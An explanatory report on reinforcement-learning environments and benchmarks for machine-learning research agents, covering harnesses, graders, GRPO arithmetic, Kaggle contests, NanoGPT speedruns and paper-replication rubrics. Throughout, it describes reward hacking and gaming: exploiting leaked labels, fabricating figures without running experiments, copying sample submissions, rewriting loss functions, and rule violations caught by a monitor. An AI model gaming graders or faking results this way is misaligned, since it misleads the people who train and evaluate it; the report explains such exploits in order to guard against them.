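# Reinforcement-learning environments for research tasks and the companies that supply them

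## What a research training environment consists of

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring the outcome and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In an environment for research tasks, a language model receives a workspace with code, data and some computing power, and an assignment typical of machine-learning research, such as improving a training script. It writes code and runs experiments for minutes or hours. A program then scores the result, and a training algorithm uses the score to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

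Reinforcement-learning environments first covered mathematics and coding, because a program can check the answers. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, trace the current wave of environments to OpenAI's o1, a model trained on such problems, and say laboratories have since extended the method to more kinds of work. AI research appeals to laboratories because a model that can run experiments takes over some of the labour of developing the next model. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), a paper from Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University on training a model for machine-learning engineering, identifies the long-term goal as recursive self-improvement, in which each improved system further improves the process that produces its successors. The nearer aim is to automate parts of the laboratories' own research.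 Laboratories also know AI research better than most outsiders do, which Barber and Denain list among the reasons for building environments in-house instead of buying them from the suppliers that multiplied in 2025.

### One small task, part by part

In a hypothetical environment, the instruction is to lower the error of an image classifier that mislabels 12% of the validation images, within one hour and on one GPU (the kind of chip on which models train). The agent, a model that acts through software, gets a folder containing the script that trains the classifier, the training images, and the validation images with their labels. Its tool is a shell that runs any command it writes.

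A language model only produces text, so it needs software, called a harness, to pick the commands out of that text, run them and return the output. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent always measures the harness and the model together. In training, too, what the model learns depends partly on the harness. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* describes running the same tasks under different harnesses. One offers a single shell tool that keeps no state between calls, while another adds a Python session whose variables persist. An agent trained under the first would have to save its intermediate results to disk, which it would rarely need to do under the second.

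An environment needs a rule for what happens when the one-hour limit runs out. In *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), the agent edits one script that trains a small language model on eight GPUs, and the sandbox (the sealed-off machine that runs the script) kills the process after 1,500 seconds. If the script has printed real validation results by then, the attempt is valid and its score is the loss it had reached. Otherwise, the attempt is invalid. An environment could instead give no credit for any run that overshoots, which would push an agent toward cautious experiments that finish early.

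The next component is the grader, the program or model that turns an attempt into a score. For the classifier, this can be a short program that loads the saved model, runs it on a held-out test (images that never entered the agent's workspace) and counts the errors. The test images are kept separate because the validation labels are in the agent's folder, and a classifier trained on those labels could show an error near zero on the validation set without being any better. An agent that exploited this would be reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task's author wanted. *Frontis-MA1* keeps the agent-visible data in one directory, the hidden answers in another, and the scoring in a separate script. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) applies the same principle to speed. When the score is running time,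 the surrounding run script measures the time, not the code that the agent edits.

Some results, such as an explanation of why the error fell, have no such number, so a short program can't score them. The usual substitute is a judge, a language model that reads the attempt and scores it, typically against a rubric, a written list of criteria ("names the change that produced the gain", "reports a run without that change"). According to Anthropic, programs are fast, cheap and reproducible but reject valid answers that don't fit the expected pattern, while judges can handle open-ended work but may give the same attempt different scores and need calibrating against human graders. Training against a program is commonly called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the term used in *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on small-budget training runs.

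The last part is the reset. Every attempt must start from the same point, so the environment has to discard the edited script, the saved models and any leftover processes. In Hugging Face's set-up, a reset call starts a fresh sandbox and returns the instruction. Tool calls then run inside the sandbox, and the grader runs once at the end. OpenEnv, an open interface for connecting environments to training software, works similarly. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), a client calls "reset" to begin and "step" for each action, and gets back an observation, a numeric reward and a flag for whether the attempt is over.

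The environment is the workspace in which the model acts. It consists of files, tools, data, compute limits and the rules that determine what each action does. A task is one assignment inside it, made up of an instruction and a grader. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) describes a task as a goal added to an environment, and notes that one environment can support any number of tasks. The image folder could also be used for "halve the size of the classifier without raising its error" or "reach the same error in half the training time". The files and tools would stay the same, but the agent would practise a different piece of research because the grader would measure a different result.

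### From rollout to weight update

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by the model in training. In one possible rollout of the classifier task, the agent reads the script, runs it once to confirm the 12%, doubles the size of the network and runs out of memory. It undoes that change, adds random cropping of the images, and gets 10.9% on the validation set. It then changes the learning-rate schedule, gets 9.5%, and stops at minute 52. The grader measures 9.7% on the held-out images. Suppose the task's author chose to give a score of 1 for anything below 10% and 0 otherwise. This rollout scores 1, and the training algorithm uses that score as the reward.

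A single reward says little. A 1 on a task that the model always solves calls for no change, while a 1 on a task that it nearly always fails is worth learning from. The algorithm therefore needs a baseline, an estimate of what the model would normally score. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to supply that estimate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which drops the second network: the model attempts the same task several times, and the average of the group serves as the baseline. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used it to train a well-known reasoning model. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

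A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where "std" is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Let the model attempt the classifier task eight times (Hugging Face's sample configuration also uses groups of eight), and let one attempt succeed. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125. The success lies 0.875 above the mean and each failure 0.125 below it. The variance is (0.875² + 7 × 0.125²) / 8 = 0.109, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.331. Dividing gives an advantage of about +2.65 for the success and −0.38 for each of the seven failures. (This follows the formula in Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, where the variance is an average over all G rollouts. Software that divides by G − 1 instead gets +2.47 and −0.35.)

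The advantage then scales the update for every token, or word fragment, that the model wrote in that rollout. Those tokens become more probable in similar circumstances if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the principle of the whole family of methods, back to the REINFORCE algorithm of 1992. The update excludes text from the environment, such as error messages, because the model did not write it. A clipping rule limits how much the training objective can gain from changing the model in any one update. The slightly changed model then makes a new group of attempts, and the cycle repeats. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 10,400 such steps for its first model, on questions that take far less computation to attempt than a task requiring an hour of GPU work.

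Later variants of GRPO change the arithmetic, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes how the best-known ones are related. Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, which its inventors identified as a source of bias between easy and hard questions. DAPO filters out groups in which every rollout scored the same. The table shows the effect of the division for a group of eight.

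| Successes out of 8 | GRPO: success / failure | Without the division: success / failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | no signal | no signal |
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.88 / −0.13 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.75 / −0.25 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.50 / −0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.13 / −0.88 |

Rare successes and rare failures both change the model a lot. The model learns nothing from a task it always solves or never solves, however much compute the eight attempts used. The pass rate, the share of rollouts that succeed, therefore matters a lot to anyone who buys or builds these tasks.

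The formula also relies heavily on the environment's author. All the tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so the successful attempt above receives +2.65 for both the learning-rate schedule and the network that ran out of memory. Only averaging over many rollouts separates the two. Zhang and colleagues describe the alternative of rewarding step-level progress as well as completion, but this requires knowing in advance which steps are progress, which is often unknown in research.

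Graded scores cause a different problem. If the grader had returned the drop in error itself, the division would have given every group the same spread, so eight attempts that differ by a tenth of a percentage point would produce advantages as large as eight that differ by ten points. Training would then reward random variation between two runs of the same script as if it were an improvement.

Infrastructure faults can also distort the formula's results. Sergio Paniego, a maintainer of OpenEnv, found that timeouts and unavailable scorers in one of his training projects were producing a reward of zero, according to the Agentic AI Foundation post. In the classifier example, if two of eight attempts succeed but the grader crashes on one of the successes, that attempt gets −0.38 instead of +1.73, and the model learns to avoid something that worked. Paniego fixed this by returning no score in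 such cases and leaving those attempts out of the group.

### One package, three uses

A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for measuring and comparing models, has the same parts as a training environment. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark built from award-winning AI papers, defines a task as a starter repository, a description and a grader, with everything running on a single GPU in about 24 hours. Benchmarking only reports the score, but a laboratory could also train on these tasks by using the score to update the model's weights.

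That changes what makes a task good. Anthropic recommends keeping a suite of tests on which an agent scores nearly 100%, since any drop warns that something broke. The same suite would be almost useless for training with GRPO. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an environment where the agent diagnoses faults in broken training jobs. The target was an average score between 0.60 and 0.75 for a mid-tier model, and the model tried scored 0.676. An early version leaked its answers through the prompts' metadata, and a simple keyword rule scored 1.000 on it. After repairs, the same rule scored 0.296. A leak of that kind makes a benchmark's scores wrong, but training on it would probably have produced a model that looks for keywords.

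The third use is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The builder runs a capable model through the environment, keeps the transcripts of rollouts that the grader scored highly, and trains on those. Barber and Denain explain that this is sometimes the better choice because a single good transcript is enough, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts that differ in score. However, failed attempts contribute nothing to supervised fine-tuning. One start-up employee told them that requests for reinforcement learning outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one, and a founder said that suppliers often can't tell how a customer uses the product. *Frontis-MA1* uses the same pool of 5,758 tasks for both supervised training and reinforcement learning.

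A model that has trained on a task can no longer be tested fairly on it. *Frontis-MA1* therefore removed from its pool every competition that also appears in MLE-Bench, the benchmark on which it reports results, and the fault-diagnosis environment has separate training and test sets.

### Loose words, and three kinds of research task

Suppliers use "environment" and "task" in different ways. In Harbor, a widely used framework for running agents in sandboxes, a task is a folder that contains an instruction, an environment and a test script. Prime Intellect, a company that hosts a public hub of environments, instead defines an environment as a set of tasks combined with a harness. Li and colleagues follow the older academic usage and also include the reward in the environment. Barber and Denain found that some people use "environment" for one container with one task and others for a whole collection.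 The meaning of "rubric" varies too, and in an earlier version of Prime Intellect's software it meant the scoring function. An offer of 500 environments may therefore mean 500 workspaces or one workspace with 500 instructions, so the buyer has to ask which.

Research tasks fall into three kinds, which differ in what the agent hands in. In engineering tasks with a measured result, like the classifier, the agent hands in working code or a trained model, and a program measures the result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a minimal version, Andrej Karpathy's AutoResearch, in which the agent changes a training script, trains for about five minutes, and keeps the change only if the validation metric improved. In paper replication, the agent starts from a published study and has to rebuild the code and reproduce the findings. A judge with a detailed rubric usually scores the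 replication, because it can be right in some parts and wrong in others. In planning and experiment-design tasks, the agent hands in a document that says which hypothesis to test and which experiments and controls to use. A judge can score this plan without anyone running the experiments.

These kinds of environment overlap. *ResearchGym* requires agents to come up with ideas as well as run experiments, but scores them only by measurement. The kind of environment still strongly affects what a model can learn. In the classifier task, someone else has already chosen the problem, the metric and the budget, and the agent practises everything after that. A planning task gives practice in some of those earlier choices and uses much less computing, but its reward depends on a judge's opinion of an experiment that nobody has run.

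## Machine-learning engineering tasks scored by a measured result

To turn an engineering problem into a task with a measured result, a designer must decide what the agent receives, what it may change, which number the grader computes and what stays hidden. The two main families of such tasks, contests and open-ended optimization, differ on these points. In a contest, the agent gets a dataset and has to predict hidden answers. In open-ended optimization, it gets a working program and has to improve it, and nobody knows how good the best possible version would be.

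### Contests from Kaggle

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. A finished competition already contains most of what a task needs: a problem description, data, a metric and a ranking of the entrants. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues at OpenAI turned 75 of these competitions into a benchmark for agents, *MLE-bench* (2024). They started with 5,673 finished competitions, left out the less carefully vetted community contests, and screened the remaining 586 by hand, rejecting any whose grading they couldn't reproduce.

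The agent receives the description, the training data and 24 hours on a machine with one GPU. It may write any code, but the predictions must come from a separate model, so it can't fill in answers from memory. It can't look up published solutions either. It submits a file of predictions, which a program compares with the hidden answers. Kaggle often keeps the original answers secret even after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from part of the public training data, usually a tenth of it.

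Human contestants can often submit up to five times a day and see a score each time. The agent in MLE-bench can check its submission file any number of times, but the check only shows whether the format is valid. The agent therefore has to set aside part of its training data to test whether a change helped.

The grader then converts the result into a medal, using Kaggle's thresholds. Bronze goes to the top 40% in a contest with fewer than 250 teams and to the top 10% in one with 1,000 or more. The benchmark's main figure is the share of attempts that would have earned any medal.

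In 2024, the best combination was OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, a harness built for Kaggle problems. It medalled in 16.9% of contests. The harness made a large difference. GPT-4o medalled in 8.7% of contests with AIDE, but in only 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose harnesses. Under those two, the agent often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting it to improve. The agents also planned poorly around their limits. They ran commands that exhausted the machine's memory and rarely accounted for how long their code would take.

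Newer agents have surpassed those scores. In April 2026, the top score on the leaderboard in OpenAI's *mle bench* repository was 77.78%, but that agent's developers had declared that it used leaked test labels. The best entries without such a declaration were two systems built mainly on Gemini 3 Pro, tied at 61.33%. Both won medals in about 80% of the easiest contests and 40 to 42% of the hardest. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports 85.71%, but it ran only once on each of seven contests from the easiest group and won six medals, so one more failure would have lowered its score to 71%.

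OpenAI also lists faults in the contests themselves. In one about requests for free pizza, a data field naming the giver reveals which requests succeeded. In another, extra files in the test folder make a perfect score trivial. OpenAI has postponed the repairs to a second version so that existing leaderboard entries stay valid. A supplier who repackages these contests as training tasks would have to fix these faults first.

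Another weakness of public contests is that the winners' solutions are online and may be in a model's training data. Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the contests hard to recognize, and GPT-4o scored about the same on the rewritten versions (8.4%) as on the originals (8.5%). They don't claim that this holds for later models.

### From testing to training

MLE-bench has no training set. *MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) assembles more than 200 Kaggle contests from MLE-bench, another benchmark and Kaggle itself, with 150 for training and 50 for evaluation. The agent again receives a description and data, writes code, and can't open the directory that holds the true answers. But each time it runs a full solution, the environment grades the predictions against those answers and returns the score. An agent has up to 15 steps and 12 hours, with no separate limit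 on submissions. In *Frontis-MA1*, the agent also sees the task score after each program it submits, along with logs and error types.

This feedback makes it easier for the agent to improve, but changes what it practises. An agent in MLE-Dojo can try several models and keep whichever scores best on the test answers, whereas in MLE-bench it first has to build its own reliable way to measure how well they perform. An agent trained only with the direct feedback would probably get less practice at this, which researchers need to do because a new problem has no test answers to score against.

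*MLGym* (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) widened the range of work an agent can submit. Its 13 tasks include predicting house prices, classifying images, teaching a simulated car to climb a hill and writing a strategy for the prisoner's dilemma, so the agent may submit a trained model, a learning algorithm or strategy code. A script then measures how well the submission performs. The agent usually starts from a working baseline that it has to beat. The models of early 2025 could do this, mostly by finding better hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), but they didn't produce new algorithms or architectures.

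Agents can be expected to adjust settings, since doing so takes little effort and the grader rewards any improvement, whatever its source. A task author who wants the agent to practise inventing methods would first have to tune the baseline's settings well enough that changing them further gains little.

### Open-ended optimization and the time budget

METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, published RE-Bench in 2024. It consists of seven research-engineering tasks, each scored by a program. Top scores are hard to reach, and more sophisticated solutions score higher. METR also had human experts attempt the tasks in timed sessions, which allowed a direct comparison with agents.

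The experts gained more from additional time than the agents did. According to Nathani and colleagues, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per task. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the best agent with 32 hours in total.

These agents date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The comparison is still useful for setting a training time limit. A two-hour limit rewards an agent for quickly finding an obvious improvement. It gives little reward for spending the first three hours understanding why the obvious improvements fail, which is plausibly how the experts pulled ahead. But an agent may not use extra time well. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 hours per contest instead of 24, its medal rate rose only from 8.7% to 11.8%.

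### One speedrun task worked through

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model has to reach a validation loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text, where loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. Every run uses one machine with eight H100 GPUs. Human participants brought the training time down from 45 minutes in June 2024 to just under three minutes a year later. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) turned the competition into an environment for agents.

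The agent receives the training script from an earlier record and may rewrite almost all of it. The environment fixes the training data, the validation data and the length of the validation sequences, and it overwrites any changes to these when the script runs. It also substitutes its own loss function, because the agent could otherwise write one that returns a low number for a bad model. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this also rules out legitimate improvements to the loss function.

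Suppose an agent starts with a script that takes 176.7 seconds, the time of one of the 2025 records. The agent removes a layer from the network. Each training step gets faster and the run finishes after 160 seconds, but the loss is 3.31, so the result doesn't count. The agent then restores the layer and stores some of the large matrices at lower numerical precision instead. This run reaches a loss of 3.28 after 172.7 seconds. If the reward is the number of seconds saved, the attempt earns 4.0. If the reward is 1 for beating the record and 0 otherwise, it earns 1.

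The second edit comes from a long search in which Jin and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to generate about 900 programs. The best program, which made that change to precision, took 172.68 seconds, about 2.5 seconds less than the human record at the time of 175.2 seconds.

During the search, however, they ranked programs by a substitute score, the average time per step multiplied by the final loss. A program with steps 10% faster and a loss of 3.40 would get a better score than the starting script (0.9 × 3.40 is 3.06, and lower is better), despite missing the target. A program that reached 3.28 in fewer steps, with each step as slow as before, would score no better than the starting script. The formula favours making each step faster over learning more from each step, even though both shorten the run. The best program found did make the steps faster. One search can't show that the formula was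 the reason, but using this score as a training reward would favour faster steps in the same way.

### Past records as 19 separate tasks

The speedrun has a public history, with a script for every record. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned that history into 19 tasks. In each, the agent gets one record's script and has to match the speed of the next. The next script stays hidden, but in some versions the agent gets a hint: pseudocode of the change, a description in plain text, or a short imitation of a research paper. The score is the share of the human speedup that the agent recovers:

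share recovered = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − next record's time)

If the old record is 200 seconds and the next is 180, an agent that gets the script down to 190 scores 0.5. An agent scores 0 if it leaves the script alone, −0.5 if it slows it to 210, and 1.5 if it beats the next human record by reaching 170.

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the speedup on average. o3-mini recovered about 40% with pseudocode, and 46% with all three hints and the best search method. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it tried to implement complicated changes and broke the script. When o3-mini built on its own earlier results instead of starting each task from the human script, it recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second and none of the third.

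These models date from early 2025, so the results do not show what agents can do now. Even then, Jin and colleagues' search beat a human record. But that search needed only one success among 900 programs, while Zhao and colleagues averaged results across 19 different advances, with at most 20 hours of running time each.

With the same grader, the hints let a task author choose whether the agent practises implementing someone else's idea from pseudocode or has to find an idea itself. Training could begin with hints and withdraw them as the agent improves, although Zhao and colleagues used the tasks only for testing.

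### Whole script or optimizer only

A newer version of the speedrun allows changes only to the optimizer, the part of the script that decides how to adjust the weights after each step. Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, a talk by a research engineer at Prime Intellect, compares the two versions. The original is scored on time, and participants can change the architecture or write faster GPU code. In the optimizer version, the score is the number of training steps needed to reach 3.28, so the time taken to compute each step doesn't affect it.

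An agent working on the whole script can therefore earn its reward through software engineering alone. In the optimizer version, it has to find a way for the model to learn more from each step, which Bakouch regards as closer to research. But a winning optimizer may be too slow to be useful. The optimizer version also costs more to run, since each attempt takes 15 to 20 minutes, compared with about two for the full speedrun.

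Prime Intellect ran two coding agents on the optimizer version, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Over roughly 10,000 runs, Claude Code got down to 2,930 steps and Codex to 2,950, compared with the best human record of 2,990. The agents could read the human records, and Prime Intellect gave them the latest ones as starting points for the last round. The results therefore show that the agents can improve on recent human work, but not that they would have reached these step counts without it.

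In a further experiment lasting five to six days, the agents combined and adjusted methods from existing papers, although Bakouch had expected them to come up with new optimizers. The best result came from a paper that only Claude had found. In an earlier round that accepted only novel ideas, the agents had more trouble beating the record. Access to the literature is thus another choice that affects what an agent practises. Prime Intellect plans separate versions with no access, with papers only, and with everything including the latest human records.

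### Turning a measurement into a reward

A task author still has to decide how a measured result becomes a reward. The raw metric is the simplest choice, but an error rate in one contest and a running time in another have different scales, and in one lower is better while in the other it may be the reverse. Medals are comparable across contests but discard most of the information. Qiang and colleagues instead use the agent's place on the human leaderboard. An agent that would have come p-th among N entries gets

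reward = 1 − p/N

which they average over Kaggle's public and private leaderboards. The difference matters for GRPO, which learns only from differences within a group of attempts. The table shows four hypothetical attempts at a contest with 1,000 teams, using a single leaderboard for simplicity.

| Place | Reward by medal | Reward by rank | GRPO advantage by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0 | 0.30 | −1.39 |
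| 500 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.42 |
| 300 | 0 | 0.70 | +0.54 |
| 150 | 0 | 0.85 | +1.27 |

None of these four attempts wins a medal, so the model would learn nothing from a reward based on medals, even though the last attempt is much better than the first. A reward based on rank would distinguish all four. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), which trains agents on artificial contests, reports medals on one benchmark and rank on another.

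Scoring by rank also has problems. OpenAI lists three contests in which the top score and the median are almost the same, so a tiny and perhaps accidental gain could move an agent up hundreds of places. Agents can also use techniques that didn't exist when the humans competed, which makes an old leaderboard easier to climb. And once an agent ranks first, further improvement earns no more credit.

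A score can also measure progress from a baseline towards a strong human result, as Zhao and colleagues do with their share of the speedup. *MLRC-Bench* does this for seven research competitions, where the best agent tested closed 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human. Agents can score above the human level on this measure, but it becomes erratic when the gap is small. The 2025 speedrun records of 176.7 and 175.2 seconds are 1.5 seconds apart, so one second of random timing variation would shift the score by 0.67.

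Partial credit matters mainly for weaker models. Only 55% of GPT-4o's attempts at MLE-bench with AIDE produced a valid submission, and a medal-based reward gives a crash the same score as a decent submission that just missed bronze. A small reward for a valid file would help such a model start learning, but an agent could collect it by copying the correctly formatted sample submission that comes with each contest. Requiring a better score than the sample's would prevent that. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which evaluates agents on the 13 MLGym tasks, records whether the agent beat the baseline and, separately, how good its intermediate submissions were.

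A held-out test protects the reward only while nobody adapts a solution to it. Chan and colleagues found that contestants had sometimes overfitted their Kaggle entries to the public leaderboard's test data, so MLE-bench uses the private leaderboard to award medals. In their longer runs, GPT-4o's medal count sometimes fell over time because AIDE had replaced a good solution with one that only looked better. The speedrun has less protection, since everyone tunes against the same validation data that decide the record. An agent that tries 900 programs will find some that suit those data by chance. A builder can guard against this by testing the final script on a second set of text that the agent has never used.

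In a contest, a given file of predictions always gets the same score, but an agent's performance varies between runs. o1-preview's medal rate doubled to 34.1% when it had eight tries per contest instead of one, and OpenAI therefore recommends at least three runs per contest. In a speedrun, the measurement itself varies, because training the same script twice gives slightly different losses and times. If the times have a standard deviation of one second, the fastest of 20 identical runs will on average be about 1.9 seconds faster than the mean, which is more than the gap between the two human records above. An agent could therefore appear to beat a record by resubmitting the same script. The optimizer speedrun addresses this by requiring a record to pass a statistical test. The test needs extra runs, which is practical when a run takes minutes but much less so when it takes a day.

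### What these tasks leave out

As in the earlier classifier example, someone has chosen the problem before the agent starts. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that MLE-bench's contests have clear problem statements, clean data and a clear metric, while in real AI research working these out is often part of the job. An agent gets no reward for noticing that the metric is poor or that a different question would be more valuable, and it never has to decide whether a project is worth continuing for another week.

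Nathani and colleagues rank research ability on a scale from 0, reproducing existing work, to 5, pursuing a research agenda over months or years. They place their own tasks at level 1, which means improving on a baseline that isn't the best known. Identifying important questions isn't part of the scale until level 4. Speedruns can go beyond level 1 because the agent starts from the best known script, but it still doesn't choose the target.

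Jin and colleagues argue that this is acceptable if the target is itself a scientific goal, because then every gain on the benchmark is a gain for the field. The speedrun partly supports their argument, since it produced Muon, an optimizer that later proved useful in training much larger models. But Bakouch reports a common complaint among speedrunners that many winning methods stop working at larger scale. The grader gives both kinds of discovery the same reward because it only tests the small model. Testing the best methods on a larger model, as Bakouch proposes, would show which ones still work, but someone would have to pay for the larger runs and decide which methods to test.

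Judging the quality of the idea instead of measuring the result wouldn't necessarily help. *MLRC-Bench* found that a language model's ratings of how innovative the agents' methods were didn't match how well those methods performed.

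## Paper-replication tasks scored by a judge

In a replication task, the agent works from a published paper without the authors' code. The grader can compare the agent's attempt with the result the paper reports. Papers leave out much of how the work was done, so the agent has to work out missing details, such as the learning rate or how the data were prepared, and test its guesses. Speedruns give less practice at this because the agent starts with a complete script. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the three largest machine-learning conferences could supply 36,000 tasks a year.

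The task is much easier when the agent also gets the original code and data. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), agents worked from the replication materials of published studies, and Claude Code reached 93.4% accuracy. It mostly installed software, fixed scripts and ran analyses, whereas an agent that starts from the paper alone has to design the experiment again.

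That freedom makes grading hard. Two faithful attempts can produce different numbers because they used different random seeds or a smaller model. An agent can also draw the expected curve without running any experiments, and a grader that only compared figures would score the fabricated curve above an honest attempt with noisy results. The grader therefore has to check whether the code, logs and results are consistent with each other.

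### PaperBench and its author-approved rubrics

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, has agents replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024, a major machine-learning conference. The agent gets a paper and clarifications from its authors, and has to write a repository with one script that regenerates the results. The benchmark then runs this script on a fresh machine, which separates results the code produces from numbers the agent typed in. Agents may browse the web but can't use the authors' own repository. A monitor found 10 violations in 646 runs, and those runs scored zero.

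The rubric for each paper is a tree. The top level lists the paper's main contributions, and each branch divides into smaller requirements until an expert could check one in less than 15 minutes. These smallest requirements are called leaves, and the 20 trees have 8,316 in total. The judge passes or fails each leaf based on whether the right code exists, whether it ran, or whether the result matches the paper. The score of a branch is the weighted average of the parts below it. For example, if a branch has one leaf for code, one for execution and one for the result, with weights of 1, 1 and 2, an agent whose code runs but gives the wrong result scores 0.5 on it. If the branch accounts for 30% of the paper, it adds 15 percentage points to the total.

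Starace and colleagues developed each rubric with one of the paper's authors, which took several weeks per paper. Grading by hand took experts tens of hours per paper, so a language model does it instead, one leaf at a time. To test this judge, they graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared the verdicts. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and random verdicts score 0.49. (F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that are correct with the share of true passes that it finds.)

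In the main experiment of 2025, the best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. o1 scored 24.4% with a different harness that kept it from stopping early. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for a machine-learning PhD scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts, while o1 scored 26.6%. o1 made most of its progress in the first hour. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports a higher score of 33.73%, but with GPT-5.4 as the judge, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI has also used ten of the papers to check whether GPT-5.2-Codex could do the work of a research engineer.

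PaperBench would be an expensive training environment. Starace and colleagues estimate that one 12-hour attempt by o1 costs about $400 and that grading it costs $66. At those prices, a GRPO group of eight attempts at a single paper would cost about $3,700, although a laboratory pays less to run its own model. PaperBench also has only 20 papers, which is few to train on, and each new rubric takes weeks to create.

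In a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, the judge reads only the code. This cuts grading to about $10 per paper, but the o1 agent that scored 24.4% on the full benchmark scored 43.4% on Code-Dev. Its scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated (0.48). *ReproAgent* (2026) reports 73.7% on Code-Dev. Training on Code-Dev would reward code that looks right to the judge, without giving the agent practice in working out why a plausible implementation produces the wrong result.

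*PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends the format to 93 tasks in fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. It reruns every submission from scratch and gives credit only for evidence the rerun produces. The best of ten agent configurations, which included GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, averaged 59.08% but scored above 90% on only 14% of the tasks. Agents often built and ran the experiment but failed to show that its output supported the paper's claim. Training on this kind of partial credit would heavily reward replications that never reach the result.

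### Replica: one missing figure per task

Falck and colleagues at the AI laboratory Inherent made replication practical for training by limiting each task to one figure. Their collection, Replica, contains 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers published between 1990 and 2026. The 242 training tasks come from machine-learning papers. The 68 test tasks come from papers that apply AI to science, such as weather forecasting or the search for new materials, so the test also measures whether the skill carries over to other fields.

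Task creation is mostly automatic. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that can read images, finds each results figure and its caption and marks where the figure lies on the page. A second check corrects the marking, and the software then permanently removes the figure from the PDF. The researchers inspected every task by hand and discarded faulty ones, such as those where part of the figure was still visible. Each paper yields 1 to 13 tasks, with a median of 2.

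The agent receives the paper, the caption of the missing figure, internet access and 60 minutes on one-seventh of an H200, a data-centre GPU. It must submit the regenerated figure, a write-up and the full history of its code. It may not look up the original paper, use an existing implementation of it or deduce the plotted values from the text.

Few recent experiments fit into an hour on a fraction of a GPU. The instructions therefore tell the agent to run the most faithful smaller version that does fit and explain what it changed. They also warn of a penalty for shrinking an experiment that would have fitted. If a figure compares two training methods on a large model, the agent might use a smaller model and fewer steps but would still have to run both methods. It has to decide what the experiment needs to test the claim, as researchers do when they try out an idea on a small scale.

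### A generated rubric and a judge that can run the code

Each task has its own rubric, which Claude Opus 4.7 writes from the paper and a short set of general instructions. It doesn't see the original figure, so that the rubric concentrates on the paper's claim instead of axis ranges and exact values. The agent never sees the rubric. The judge scores five dimensions from 0 to 1:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original;
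- how well the results support the paper's claim;
- whether the code implements the experiment that the paper describes;
- how well the agent used its time and computing power;
- whether it followed the rules and reported its work honestly.

One of the tasks comes from a 2002 paper on LSTMs, an older type of neural network. The missing figure shows how much training a network needs before it can measure the time between signals. The paper claims that adding "peephole" connections improves this. An agent gets no credit for implementation if it trains only one of the two versions, and 0.5 if it uses the same standard network for both and changes only a setting. Full credit requires building both versions and comparing them over several time intervals, but the agent may use fewer repetitions than the paper did. An agent whose results differ from the paper's can still score well on the claim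 if it shows the comparison and explains the difference.

The judge is GPT-5.5, running in the coding tool Codex. It has ten minutes in the agent's workspace, where it can read the code, follow the agent's steps, rerun the programs and look at the original figure. It then averages the five scores. The table illustrates this with three invented attempts.

| Dimension | Honest but noisy result | Faked figure, judge notices | Faked figure, judge doesn't notice |
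|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Claim | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Implementation | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Effort | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Honesty | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
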